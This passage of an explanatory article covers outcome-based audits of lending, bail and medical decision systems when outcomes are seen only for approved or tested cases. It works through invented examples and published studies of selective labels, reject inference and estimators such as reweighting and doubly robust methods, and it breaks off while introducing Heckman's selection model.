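# Auditing algorithmic decisions by their outcomes: selective labels, delayed outcomes and counterfactuals

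## What is an outcome-based audit, and which outcomes can it see?

Banks, courts, hospitals and employers make thousands of similar decisions about people, and many now use a statistical model to make those decisions or advise on them. An outcome-based audit assesses such a decision system by the results recorded after its decisions, over many cases, such as whether borrowers repaid, defendants returned to court or patients recovered. Doing this continuously is called outcome monitoring. The method is the same whether a person, a model, or a person advised by a model made the decisions.

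The word "audit" has other uses. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), computer scientists mostly mean a suite of tests on a system's inputs and outputs to check whether it behaves as intended, while people outside the field often mean a wider check against norms and regulations. The audits discussed here are closest to what the report calls algorithmic impact evaluation, the study of what a system does to people after its launch. The distinction matters because a lending model could treat identical files identically, use no forbidden variable, and still turn away hundreds of people who would have repaid. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, recommends that regulators have high-risk systems evaluated against meaningful outcomes in the setting where they operate, and not only through audit procedures fixed in advance.

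In individual review, by contrast, a person examines a single decision, before or soon after it takes effect, and can change it. A loan officer who rereads a refused application and finds that the software misread the applicant's salary can reverse the refusal the same afternoon. An outcome-based audit doesn't help that applicant, because it uses totals compiled after the decisions were made. But the officer doesn't know whether the applicant would repay, and can find out only by making the loan and waiting.

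### One applicant, two potential outcomes

A potential outcome is what would happen to a case under a given decision, whether or not anyone takes that decision. For a loan applicant, Y(approve) is 1 if they would default on the loan and 0 if they would repay it. Y(refuse) is uninformative in lending, since nobody can default on a loan they never had. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, gives it a fixed value and ignores it.

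If the lender approves, it eventually learns Y(approve), but if it refuses, Y(approve) is a counterfactual, the potential outcome of the decision it did not take. Better record-keeping cannot recover this outcome, because each case gets only one decision and shows only that decision's outcome. Statisticians call this the fundamental problem of causal inference (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*).

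In terms of potential outcomes, a good decision approves someone who would repay or refuses someone who would default. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) evaluates bail decisions with a similar two-by-two table, which compares the judge's decision (release on a signature, or demand cash) with what the arrested person would do if released on a signature. It borrows terms from classification, calling a release that goes wrong a "false negative" and a needless demand for cash a "false positive". Those terms are easy to get backwards, so "false approval" and "false refusal" are safer. A false approval is an approved case that turns out badly, and a false refusal is a refused case that would have turned out well.

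Now suppose an invented lender with 1,000 applications. It approves 600 and refuses 400. Of the 600 borrowers, 30 default and 570 repay. Its records fill the table this far:

| | Would repay | Would default | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lender approves | 570 (good approvals) | 30 (false approvals) | 600 |
| Lender refuses | ? (false refusals) | ? (good refusals) | 400 |

An audit of the approved loans finds that 570 of 600 decisions, or 95%, were good. This figure is correct for approvals, but it is the only percentage of good decisions that the records can supply, because they won't show whether rejected applicants would have repaid, however long the auditor waits.

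This lender is hypothetical, so we can fill in the missing row by assuming that 100 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted and the other 300 would have repaid. The lender then made the right decision on 670 of the 1,000 applications (570 good approvals and 100 good refusals), or 67%. Of its 330 mistakes, 300 were refusals of applicants who would have repaid, and those outcomes are never observed.

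An auditor who doesn't know which refused applicants would have repaid could say only that between 57% and 97% of the decisions were right. The share is 57% if every refused applicant would have repaid and 97% if every one would have defaulted. These limits are called bounds, the lowest and highest values of a quantity that are compatible with the data and the stated assumptions (here, none).

A lender that approved everybody would be right 870 times out of 1,000, compared with 670 under the actual policy. Whether that makes the actual policy worse depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Ben-Michael and colleagues give a false approval a weight of 1 and a false refusal a weight of ℓ, then add up the losses. The lender's average loss per application is 0.03 + 0.30ℓ, while approving everybody would give 0.13. The lender's policy is therefore better when ℓ is below one third, that is, when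 a default is more than three times as bad as losing a good customer. That may well be true for the lender, who loses the principal in one case and some interest in the other. But D'Amour observes that the errors visible in the data affect the lender's profits most directly, while the invisible ones mostly affect the applicant. An audit confined to visible outcomes therefore tends to count the errors that its sponsor already has a reason to care about.

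### Three obstacles

The blank row is a case of *selective labels*, which are outcomes recorded only when an earlier decision went one way. (In machine learning, a "label" is the recorded answer that a model learns to predict.) A judge must release a defendant to find out whether they return to court. An employer learns how the people it hires perform, but not how the people it rejected would have performed. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer, 2026) studies a heart condition that doctors can confirm only by an invasive examination of the coronary arteries, so the much larger group of patients who are never sent for the examination have no confirmed diagnosis either way. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists further cases from child welfare, financial auditing, content moderation and wildlife conservation.

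D'Amour once advised a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its human loan officers. When the model would have refused a loan that the officers had made, the company could easily check whether the borrower had repaid. It had no outcome to check when the model would have made a loan that the officers had refused. A company in that position can use repayment records to test whether it should lend less, but not whether it should lend more.

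*Label delay* is the time between a decision and the moment its outcome becomes known. It can be long in mortgage lending, where *How Costly is Noise?* (2021) measures applicants' payment behaviour 24 months after the application. If the lender in the running example did the same, its 95% would describe decisions that were already two years old, perhaps from a model it had since replaced. Some outcomes never become usable data, such as crimes that nobody reports. Auditors then use a proxy outcome, a measure that replaces the outcome of interest because it is quicker or easier to obtain. Research on hiring discrimination relies heavily on the "callback", the invitation to interview. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (2021) cites a review of over 100 field experiments on racial discrimination by employers, of which only 13 followed applicants past the callback to a job offer, although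 substantial further discrimination happens after the callback. A proxy can also reverse an audit's conclusion. Liu and colleagues describe an American healthcare algorithm that seemed equally well calibrated for Black and white patients when judged by their later healthcare costs. Black patients had lower costs than white patients with similar needs because they had poorer access to care, and an evaluation against more direct measures of health exposed a large disparity.

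The last obstacle arises even when every outcome is recorded on time. In *outcome performativity*, a prediction prompts an action that changes the outcome it was meant to predict. *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a model that estimates a patient's risk of an unplanned readmission to hospital within 30 days. A doctor who sees a high estimate books a follow-up appointment five days after discharge. If the appointment prevents a readmission, the model looks wrong because the doctor acted on its prediction. Outcome performativity also occurs in lending, when a lender charges risky-looking borrowers more and the higher instalments push some of them into default.

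*Ground(less) Truth* (2023) treats such effects of the decision on the outcome separately from selective labels. The distinction is worth keeping because the two problems have different remedies, but the same decision can cause both. In bail cases, for example, a defendant in jail can't miss a court date, so detention changes the outcome and also hides what the defendant would have done if free.

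### When can the visible cases stand in for the missing ones?

Filling in the lender's blank row requires an assumption about how the refused applicants compare with the approved ones. The crudest is that both groups would default at the same rate, 5%. That would mean 20 of the 400 refused applicants would have defaulted, but the true number is 100. The estimate is too low because the lender refused the applicants who looked riskier.

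A more careful version compares cases with the same recorded features. It assumes that outcomes are *missing at random*, meaning that among such cases, whether the outcome is seen doesn't depend on what it is. In lending, this means that approved and refused applicants with identical files would default equally often if they all received loans. Despite the name, the lender doesn't have to refuse people at random, and may refuse low earners far more often than high earners. (Causal inference has a closely related condition called "unconfoundedness".) Under this assumption, the auditor can use the default rate of approved applicants for refused applicants with the same recorded features.

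*Unobservables*, which D'Amour calls "intangibles", break the assumption. They are facts that influenced the decision and bear on the outcome but are missing from the data. An officer might hear in conversation that the applicant expects to lose her job, or a judge might be swayed by how a defendant behaves in the courtroom. When loan officers act on such facts, refused applicants are probably riskier than approved applicants who look identical in the data, so the approved group's default rate probably understates theirs. An officer's dislike of an accent is also missing from the data, but if accents have no bearing on repayment, the dislike doesn't bias the auditor's estimate, even though it is unjust to the applicant.

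*The price of a weak shadow variable* (Bücker, 2026), a statistical paper with an application to credit scoring, considers what happens when the chance of seeing an outcome depends on the outcome itself, even among cases with the same features. The data alone then do not determine how the outcomes are distributed. More data of the same kind don't help, so the analyst has to bring in further structure from outside.

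Comparing like with like also requires *overlap*, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of each decision, so that comparable observed cases exist. A lender that refuses everyone with a credit score below 600 has no borrowers with a score of 550, so an auditor can estimate the default rate at that score only by extrapolating from people with better scores.

These two conditions tend to fail in different places. When a fully automatic lender applies a fixed cut-off to recorded data, nothing outside the file can influence the decision, so missing at random holds almost by definition, but overlap fails completely. Human loan officers disagree with one another and with themselves, so similar files get different answers and overlap is more plausible. But they disagree partly because they notice things the file leaves out, which can violate missing at random. *Identification and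 Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains a single answer for the quantities it studies only under both conditions, with overlap in a strict form. For decision-makers who may know more than the record, such as judges, it gives a range of possible answers, and only for a particular way of counting losses.

*Random assignment* satisfies both conditions. If the lender decided a portion of its applications by coin toss, neither the file nor the officer's hunch would influence those decisions, and every applicant in that portion would have a chance of each answer. The approved applicants would then be a fair sample of everyone in that portion. But the lender would have to lend to people it expects to default, and a court using the same method would have to jail people by lot. Ben-Michael and colleagues use a milder design, in which they randomise whether the judge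 sees an algorithm's recommendation and leave the decision to the judge.

### How the problem got its names

Several fields discovered the problem of missing outcomes independently and gave it their own names. In medicine it is called *verification bias*, and the usual reference is Begg and Greenes (1983). A doctor wants to know how good a screening test is, but usually only patients with a worrying result have the definitive examination. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) gives an invented example with 500 patients. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them; 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds disease in 50. Of the 400 with a normal scan, 40 have a biopsy, which finds disease in 5. An analyst who counts only biopsied patients concludes that the scan catches 50 of 55 diseased people, a sensitivity of 91%.

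Begg and Greenes's correction applies the disease rate among biopsied patients in each group to the whole group. Two thirds of the 100 patients with abnormal scans is about 67 diseased patients, and one eighth of the 400 with normal scans is 50 more. By this estimate, the scan catches 67 of 117 diseased patients, or 57%. The correction assumes that biopsy results are missing at random, since it treats the 40 biopsied patients with normal scans as typical of all 400. It is also fragile, because a single patient can change the result substantially. In Cronin and Vickers's example, finding one diseased patient instead of two among the biopsied patients with normal scans raises the corrected figure from 77% to 87%.

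For a long time, researchers often overlooked the problem. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review by Greenes and Begg of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, which found unrecognised verification bias in 26% of them. Another review found verification bias in 54% of 112 studies in major journals. The second figure also includes bias that researchers had recognised, so the two percentages don't show a trend.

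Economists met the same problem when studying wages. *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error* (Heckman 1977, a working paper published in revised form in *Econometrica* in 1979) deals with surveys that record market wages only for women who have jobs. Women who would earn little may stay at home, so an analysis of the recorded wages mixes up what determines pay with what determines who works. Heckman treated the missing data as a missing variable. The analyst first models each person's probability of appearing in the sample, then adds a term derived from that probability to the wage equation. The standard method assumes that the unmeasured influences on working and on wages jointly follow a normal distribution. Heckman remarked that competent analysts already knew about selection bias, but that accepted practice was to ignore it in the estimates and mention it in the text.

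In credit scoring, attempts to work out how refused applicants would have behaved are called *reject inference*. The worry, as Banasik describes it in *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection*, is that lenders build their scoring models only on people they earlier thought creditworthy, and the few bad payers among them probably look much like the good ones. *Can reject inference ever work?* (1993) states that the status of rejected applicants "will never be known", which is true of the loan they didn't get. *How Costly is Noise?* partly gets around this by following refused mortgage applicants through their credit reports to see whether they fell behind on other debts. This is informative, but a missed card payment is still a proxy for a missed mortgage payment.

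Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues introduced the term "selective labels" in 2017, in *The Selective Labels Problem*. They asked whether a model could make better decisions than people do, with bail as a leading example, and proposed a method called contraction that uses differences between decision-makers. In Heckman's example, the women who stay out of work select themselves, and in a screening study selection depends largely on the test result. In the bail problem, the judges select, using facts that may not be on file, and their decisions are also the ones the model has to improve on.

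## How misleading is an audit that counts only approved cases?

Based on its records, 95% of the invented lender's decisions appear good, but the true share was 67%. The figures differ because the lender approves the applications it considers safe, and the audit counts only those.

An auditor can calculate each of the following measures from the 600 approved loans, but only the first comes out right:

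| Measure | Approved loans only | All 1,000 applications |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Default rate among approved applicants | 5% | 5% |
| Share of decisions that were right | 95% | 67% |
| Share of would-be defaulters refused | 0% (0 of 30) | 77% (100 of 130) |
| Share of would-be repayers approved | 100% (570 of 570) | 66% (570 of 870) |

The bottom two rows would show 0% and 100% for any lender, because a file of approved loans contains only people the lender approved. Testing a new model on the old loans is more informative, since the new model would refuse some of the 600. But the test covers only the 30 defaulters the old system approved, and leaves out the 100 would-be defaulters it refused.

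An audit of approved cases can still give an accurate default rate among approved applicants, because that rate depends only on them. A lender needs it to set money aside for losses, but it is a poor measure of how well the lender decides, because the lender can improve it by refusing more people. Suppose the lender also refuses 100 of the 600 applicants it now approves, and 15 of those 100 would have defaulted and 85 would have repaid. The default rate falls from 5% to 3%, and the apparent share of good decisions rises from 95% to 97%, but the true share, counting refused applicants too, falls from 67% to 60%.

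An audit that counts only approvals overstates a system's accuracy whenever approvals are right more often than refusals. This is normal in lending, because even risky applicants usually repay. Three quarters of the people our lender refused would have repaid, so most of those refusals were wrong as predictions about individuals, even if they made financial sense.

### Comparing error rates between groups

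Auditors often want to know whether a system makes more mistakes about one group of people than about another. Suppose the lender's applicants belong to two groups of 500:

| | Approved, repaid | Approved, defaulted | Refused, would repay | Refused, would default |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Group A | 380 | 20 | 50 | 50 |
| Group B | 190 | 10 | 250 | 50 |

The lender approves 88% of the people in group A who would repay, but only 43% of those in group B. An audit that counts only approved cases would miss this gap and suggest that the lender judges both groups equally well, because 5% of borrowers in each group default. Group B is slightly safer overall, since 12% of its people would default, compared with 14% in group A.

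*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves that, under three definitions of fairness, a gap of zero between groups among accepted cases doesn't imply a gap of zero in the whole population. The first definition requires the same proportion of qualified people in each group, and the second requires the same accuracy. The third, "equality of opportunity", requires the system to approve the same share of people who would repay in each group. For equality of opportunity, the gap measured among accepted cases is always zero because everyone in the data was approved, so a regulator who ran this test on repayment records would pass every lender.

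The problem gets worse if a developer trains a system to shrink the measured gap. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that such a system can learn to accept people with similar repayment prospects from each group. The accepted populations then look alike, which hides the difference between the full populations.

Selective labels don't affect a comparison of acceptance rates, because it doesn't use outcomes. Here it would show that the lender approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B. That gap is a good reason to investigate, but acceptance rates alone can't show whether different repayment prospects explain it.

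### A lender that approved applicants at random

Direct evidence on the size of the error is rare, because a lender has to lend to people it would normally refuse. Monedo, a financial technology company, did this with small consumer loans in Spain. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 39,579 applications that Monedo accepted after scoring them, 18,047 that it rejected, and 1,967 that it approved without scoring, in order to obtain an unbiased sample. Each application had 2,409 recorded features. The paper counts a loan as bad if the customer fell behind on payments for at least three consecutive months.

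Of the loans Monedo approved after scoring, 39% went bad, compared with 66% of those it approved without scoring. Anyone who treated the borrowers approved after scoring as typical applicants would have badly underestimated the risk of lending to everyone.

Monedo is also an exception to the rule that counting only approvals overstates a lender's accuracy. The dataset contains more accepted than rejected applications, so its proportions can't match the real applicant pool, but Kozodoi and colleagues put the historical acceptance rate at 20 to 40%. If the random sample is typical of Monedo's applicants, between 73% and 84% of the loans it refused would have gone bad. Its refusals would then have been right more often than its approvals, of which 61% turned out well, so an audit of approvals alone would have understated its accuracy.

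In their main experiment, the researchers tested how well a lender can predict the performance of a new scorecard before using it. A scorecard is a model that estimates each applicant's probability of default. They trained one on accepted loans, estimated its performance in several ways and checked the estimates against the random sample. One measure was the bad rate among the 20 to 40% of applicants whom the scorecard ranked as safest. The true figure was about 24%. The usual method, which tests the scorecard on accepted loans held back from training, was typically off by 3.6 percentage points.

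The usual method did worse on the AUC, which is the probability that a scorecard rates a randomly chosen bad customer as riskier than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The scorecard's true AUC was about 0.80, and the method's estimate was typically off by 0.12. An error of that size could make a mediocre scorecard look excellent, or an excellent one look mediocre. Reweighting the accepted loans to resemble the applicant pool gave almost the same errors, 3.2 points on the bad rate and 0.13 on the AUC.

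Kozodoi and colleagues reduced those errors to 1.3 points and 0.01 by adding the refused applicants to the test data. They drew a random outcome for each one, using the default probability from an existing scorecard, and averaged the results over many draws. They also inferred outcomes for selected refused applicants and added them to the scorecard's training data, which lowered the bad rate among accepted applicants from 23.9% to 22.1%.

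Better evaluation was worth more than better training. The researchers calculated that using their corrected estimates to decide what share of applicants to accept would gain $29.27 per loan, which they describe as about 8% more profit. Training on the inferred outcomes added $2.97. The difference makes sense because a slightly better ranking changes the decision for a few borderline applicants, whereas a wrong estimate of the default rate can lead a lender to make far too many or too few loans.

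The dollar amounts deserve some caution because they come from a calculation with assumed loan terms (an average loan of $375 at 17.33% interest, with half the money lost in a default), based partly on American statistics. They are also hard to reconcile with another result in the same paper. A gain of $29.27 on a $375 loan is 7.8 cents per dollar lent, but the paper puts the maximum gain from better evaluation at 5.67 cents. The journal version, *Fighting sampling bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2025), reports maximum gains of 5.76 cents for evaluation and 2.07 for training. The gain from evaluation is still larger, but by a factor of about three rather than ten.

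In the researchers' simulations, testing on accepted cases also became more misleading as the acceptance rate fell. A bank that approves 95% of applications can't see whether the other 5% would have been repaid, while a lender that approves one in five is missing that information for 80%.

### Heart disease and the patients nobody tested

For Monedo, measuring the scorecard's performance on accepted cases gave a figure of the wrong size. Such measurements can also have the wrong sign. Schubert and colleagues studied the heart condition that only an invasive examination can confirm, and tested models that read electrocardiograms (ECGs), recordings of the heart's electrical activity. Their hospital data covered 2,437 emergency visits after which the patient had the examination, called catheterisation, within ten days, and 65,854 for which doctors ordered neither catheterisation nor a stress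 test. Confirmed diagnoses therefore existed for fewer than 4% of these two groups of visits combined.

The researchers further trained three existing ECG models on the catheterised patients to predict who would receive a stent or bypass surgery. Among these patients, the models had respectable AUCs of 0.740 to 0.770. The researchers then applied the models to the untested patients and checked whether higher scores predicted major cardiac events, such as death, in the next 30 days. The AUCs were 0.381 to 0.478, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so patients the models ranked as safer tended to fare worse.

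The reversal comes from how doctors choose whom to test. Suppose 100 patients have an abnormal ECG and 1,000 have a normal one. Doctors catheterise 80 of the first group and find disease in 32, or 40%. They catheterise only 20 of the second group, those with alarming symptoms or blood results, and find disease in 12, or 60%. A model trained on the tested patients and given only the ECG will predict a higher risk for patients with normal ECGs, even though hardly any of the 980 untested patients in that group have the disease.

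More data would not correct this. In a simulation, Schubert and colleagues gave the model the exact risks among tested patients, so it made no estimation error, and the ranking still reversed among untested patients. This happened only when both doctors selected patients using information the model lacked and a good part of the disease was invisible on the ECG. With fully targeted testing, the AUC fell below 0.5 once invisible cases made up roughly 35 to 40% of all cases.

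A second experiment supports the explanation. The researchers trained separate models for different forms of the disease on records from a hospital in Chongqing and applied them to the same untested patients. Models for three types of heart attack had AUCs of 0.680 to 0.709. A model for unstable angina, which can occur without any change in the ECG, had an AUC of 0.310. Among the tenth of patients it scored lowest, 34.3% had a major cardiac event within 30 days, compared with 5.7% among the tenth it scored highest. A model trained on all the forms together had an AUC of 0.517, because the useful and misleading patterns roughly cancelled out.

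The study's main weakness is how it measures outcomes for untested patients. Nobody knows which of them had blocked arteries, so the study uses events within 30 days as a proxy. A missed case may cause no event in that time, and an event may have another cause. The drop from about 0.75 to about 0.43 therefore reflects a different outcome as well as different patients. But the heart-attack models predicted the same events in the same patients reasonably well, so the proxy alone probably doesn't explain why the three original models fell below chance. Those three models would have passed an audit limited to catheterised patients.

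### When "untested" becomes "healthy"

Schubert and colleagues treated the untested patients' diagnoses as unknown. Many medical datasets instead record untested patients as negative. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* gives the example of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Several definitions of sepsis rely on a blood culture, so a patient who never had one counts as not having sepsis. Researchers accept this because a model trained only on tested patients might apply to only a small fraction of hospital patients.

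*Disparate Censorship & Undertesting* (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022) examines what happens when doctors also test some groups more than others. It calls a difference in testing rates between groups "disparate censorship", and uses "undertesting" for the narrower case in which patients at equal risk have different chances of being tested. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 patients in each of two groups have a disease, and doctors test 80 of the sick patients in one group but only 50 in the other. The records show the disease in 8% of the first group and 5% of the second, so a model trained on them can learn that the second group is healthier. If the model predicts that the 50 missed patients in the second group are healthy, an audit against the same records counts those predictions as correct.

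This is worse than a blank row, because the auditor can't tell from the data that an outcome is missing. The equivalent in lending is to record every refused applicant as a defaulter. Our lender would then appear to be right 97% of the time, the best result compatible with its data. In both settings, the invented label makes the decision not to test or lend correct by definition. Kozodoi and colleagues tried the lending version as a way of training scorecards, and it ranked last of ten methods. The bad rate among accepted applicants was 31.4%, compared with 23.9% when they ignored refused applicants. It performed this badly even though the label was probably right for most of the people Monedo refused.

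The University of Michigan's *Accounting for bias in medical data* describes a study that found unequal testing in emergency departments. Testing rates were up to 4.5% higher for white patients than for Black patients of the same age and sex with the same complaints and urgency score. Differences in hospital admission explained part of the gap. The comparison doesn't show how many illnesses doctors missed, because some of the additional tests may have been unnecessary.

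A gap in testing rates doesn't always distort a model. Chang and colleagues show that even when doctors undertest one group, the model will rank patients equally well in both groups if the groups have the same mix of features and patients with the same features have the same risk in either group. Undertesting also doesn't distort the model if the untested patients really were healthy. Equal testing rates, however, don't guarantee that patients at the same risk are equally likely to be tested, since doctors may test 20% of each group when one group is twice as sick.

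When undertesting hides illness, the error can sustain itself. The model underestimates risk in the undertested group, doctors who follow the model order fewer tests for that group, and the next set of training records contains even fewer confirmed cases.

### Retraining on approved cases

Lenders face a similar loop when they regularly retrain a model on their latest borrowers. In *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) show how bad the results can be, using an example small enough to work through by hand.

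Every applicant in the example would repay. Applicants differ in one feature, x, which is −1 for 90% of them and +1 for the other 10%. The model has one adjustable number, θ, which can be anything from 0 to a maximum B. It gives each applicant the score θx, converts the score into a probability of repayment (a score of 0 means 50%), and approves anyone whose score is at least 0. Retraining chooses the θ that minimises the standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities.

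If the lender could see everybody's outcome, the average penalty would be

0.9 × log(1 + exp(θ)) + 0.1 × log(1 + exp(−θ)).

The first term comes from the applicants with x = −1, all of whom repay although a positive θ marks them as risky. This term dominates, so the penalty increases with θ and the best choice is θ = 0. Everyone then has a score of 0 and receives a loan.

Suppose the lender starts with θ = 1 and sees only its borrowers' outcomes. It approves the 10% with x = +1, and all of them repay. The penalty on this group is log(1 + exp(−θ)), which shrinks as θ grows, so retraining pushes θ to B. If B is 5, the model gives the approved group a 99.3% chance of repaying and everyone else 0.7%. Further rounds change nothing, because the lender never sees outcomes for the applicants it wrongly rejects. An audit of approved loans would find no defaults, although the lender is wrong about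 nine applicants in ten.

The same thing happens in just one round from any starting value above 0, even if the loans don't affect anyone's ability to repay. The example proves that retraining *can* go this wrong, but its model is more restricted than a realistic scorecard, and the restrictions contribute to the failure. The model can't raise everyone's score at once, and θ can't be negative, although a negative value would fit the full data better.

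Valdrighi and colleagues also ran a more realistic simulation based on American credit scores, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. Retraining on accepted applicants still ended further from the full-information solution than their method did, which allows for the worst plausible outcomes among refused applicants. A method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost the same as retraining on accepted applicants alone.

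The simulated lender in *Fighting Sampling Bias* did less badly over 500 rounds of retraining. It accepted a fixed share of applicants each time, so it couldn't reject a growing share of them, and its scorecard slowly improved as the data accumulated. Even so, the bad rate among the applicants it ranked safest was on average six percentage points higher than with a scorecard trained on everyone's outcomes. The lender would have had trouble noticing this, because the scorecard appeared to have a bad rate of 1.4% when tested on past borrowers, whom earlier versions had already screened, compared with 21% among new applicants.

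## Can the missing outcomes be inferred from the data that exist?

The lender has no repayment records for the 400 people it refused, but it still has their applications. Statisticians have several ways of using such files to estimate the missing outcomes. Suppose the only useful fact in the files is whether an applicant's income is high or low:

| | Applied | Approved | Refused | Defaults among approved | Default rate among approved |
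| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High income | 500 | 450 | 50 | 9 | 2% |
| Low income | 500 | 150 | 350 | 21 | 14% |

Most of the refused applicants have low incomes, and low-income borrowers default more often. An estimate of the default rate for all applicants that adjusts for income should therefore be higher than the 5% rate among borrowers.

### Imputation, reweighting and a combination of the two

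*Imputation* replaces each missing outcome with a prediction based on similar cases. 2% of high-income borrowers default, so about 1 of the 50 refused applicants with high incomes would have defaulted. The rate for low-income borrowers is 14%, which implies about 49 defaults among the other 350 refused applicants. Adding these 50 to the 30 observed defaults gives 80 per 1,000 applicants, or 8%.

The analyst has to keep the predictions as probabilities. Neither band has a default rate above 50%, so assigning each refused applicant the more likely outcome would record all 400 as good payers and lower the estimate to 3%.

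*Reweighting*, also called inverse probability weighting, leaves the missing outcomes blank and counts some of the observed ones more heavily. Each borrower gets a weight of 1 divided by the chance that the lender approves someone with the same features:

estimated default rate = (1/n) × the sum of y / p(x) over approved applicants

Here n is the number of applicants, approved or not, y is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment, and p(x) is the chance of approval for someone with features x. The lender approves 90% of high-income applicants, so each high-income borrower has a weight of 1.11. It approves 30% of low-income applicants, so each low-income borrower has a weight of 3.33 and represents themselves and 2.33 refused applicants. The 9 high-income defaults then count as 10 and the 21 low-income defaults as 70, which again gives a total of 80.

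With only two income bands, the methods have to agree, because they use the same numbers in a different order. With hundreds of features they can disagree, since imputation depends on a good model of repayment and reweighting on a good model of approval. A *doubly robust* estimate combines them. For each applicant, the analyst calculates

m(x) + (d / p(x)) × (y − m(x))

and then averages the results. Here m(x) is the predicted probability of default, and d is 1 for approved applicants and 0 for refused ones. A refused applicant contributes only the prediction. An approved applicant also contributes the prediction's error, weighted to represent similar people who were refused.

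The method gets its name because its estimate can still be correct when one of the two models is wrong. Suppose the repayment model wrongly predicts a 5% default rate for everyone, or 50 defaults in total. Among approved borrowers, that means 22.5 defaults in the high-income band, where there were 9, and 7.5 in the low-income band, where there were 21. The weighted errors are −15 and +45, so the total becomes 50 − 15 + 45 = 80. If instead the repayment model is right and the approval model wrongly gives everyone a 60% chance of approval, the errors within each band add up to zero and the total is still 80. The method has a narrower use in credit scoring because, as Kozodoi and colleagues point out, it needs a measure that assigns a loss to each loan. The AUC doesn't do this, because it compares pairs of customers.

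The true default rate, however, is 13%. All three methods assume that outcomes are missing at random, given income, but in this example refused applicants would have defaulted twice as often as approved applicants in the same income band, at 4% against 2% for high incomes and 28% against 14% for low incomes. That makes 100 defaults among the refused (2 with high incomes and 98 with low incomes), but the methods estimate only 50. The loan officers must have noticed something that isn't in the files. A doubly robust estimate can correct for a mistake in one of its two models, but not for a missing fact that affects both approval and repayment.

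Reweighting also makes estimates less precise when approvals are rare. If the lender had approved only 5 of the 500 low-income applicants, each would have a weight of 100, and one more default would raise the estimated rate by ten percentage points. A common measure of this loss of precision is the effective sample size, which Bücker analyses. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. For the lender's actual 600 loans it is 450, a modest loss.

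### Imputed outcomes and comparisons between groups

An auditor might also use imputed outcomes to compare groups. In the earlier example, 5% of borrowers defaulted in both group A and group B. If the auditor assumes the same default rate among refused applicants, the lender appears to be right about 77% of group A and 41% of group B. The true figures are 86% and 48%.

In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues show that the distortion in each group's figure equals its refusal rate multiplied by the average prediction error among its refused applicants. The lender refuses 20% of group A and the imputed repayment rate for those applicants is 45 percentage points too high, so the distortion is 9 points. It refuses 60% of group B and the error is 11.7 points, so the distortion is 7 points. The measured gap between the groups is 36 points instead of 38, which is close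 only because the two distortions mostly cancel.

Nobody can observe the prediction error among refused applicants, so Valdrighi and colleagues estimate an upper limit for it. They reweight everyone accepted under any earlier version of the policy to resemble the people it currently refuses. Their algorithm then tries to keep the imputed gap and the possible distortion each below half of the gap the user will tolerate. In simulations based partly on real data, it was about as fair as an algorithm given every outcome. But the simulated decisions depended only on recorded features. If loan officers acted on what they heard in conversation, the correction would fail for the same reason that reweighting gave 8% instead of 13%.

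### Why a consistent lender can be harder to audit

If software replaces the loan officers and refuses everyone below a fixed credit score, overlap fails for those applicants. Reweighting is then impossible because it would mean dividing by their chance of approval, which is zero.

Imputation still produces a number, but that number depends on how the analyst extends a curve. Suppose a lender's cut-off is 650, and its borrowers default at a rate of 4% around a score of 700 and 2% around 750. Risk that rises in a straight line as scores fall would fit these records perfectly, and so would risk that doubles with every 50-point drop. The default rate at 600 would be 8% in the first case and 16% in the second.

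Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, faced this problem with the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that scores arrested people for judges in Dane County, Wisconsin. The tool adds up published weights for nine risk factors, so no one could have received a different score. The researchers used data on 1,891 first-arrest cases to study whether other scoring rules would lead to better outcomes. They considered every curve of a given type that fitted the data, rather than picking one, and looked for a rule that would do no worse than the existing one even under the least favourable curve.

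They found that classifying people as lower risk would be a safe improvement to the tool's flag for violent crime, but only if the harm assigned to a new violent crime was low enough. For the release recommendations, the data were too noisy to justify any change. This cautious approach is biased toward the existing rule. It keeps that rule whenever the evidence is poor, and the evidence is poor partly because the rule never varied.

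An auditor has 150 outcomes to work with if human officers approve 30% of low-income applicants, however erratic their reasons, but none if software refuses them all. An automated system can therefore be harder to audit by its outcomes than an inconsistent human, although it's much easier to find out why it refused a particular person. Human decisions can lack overlap too. In New Hampshire, for example, people arrested for murder may be ineligible for pre-trial release (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018, *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*).

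Automation doesn't guarantee that outcomes are missing at random, either. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that staff may override the scorecard because of a court judgment that isn't among the recorded features. They add that a new privacy rule may stop the lender from using a feature that an earlier scorecard relied on, so that a once-recorded reason for refusal can no longer be observed.

*A Review of Causal Decision Making* (2025) describes a trade-off in recording more about each applicant. Each added feature leaves less unobserved but makes overlap harder to achieve. The lender has 150 low-income borrowers. If the auditor also matches applicants on occupation, age and postcode, many refused applicants will no longer have an approved counterpart.

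### Modelling what the officers knew

The selection model that Heckman developed for wages doesn't require outcomes to be missing at random. It describes approval and outcome with two linked equations:

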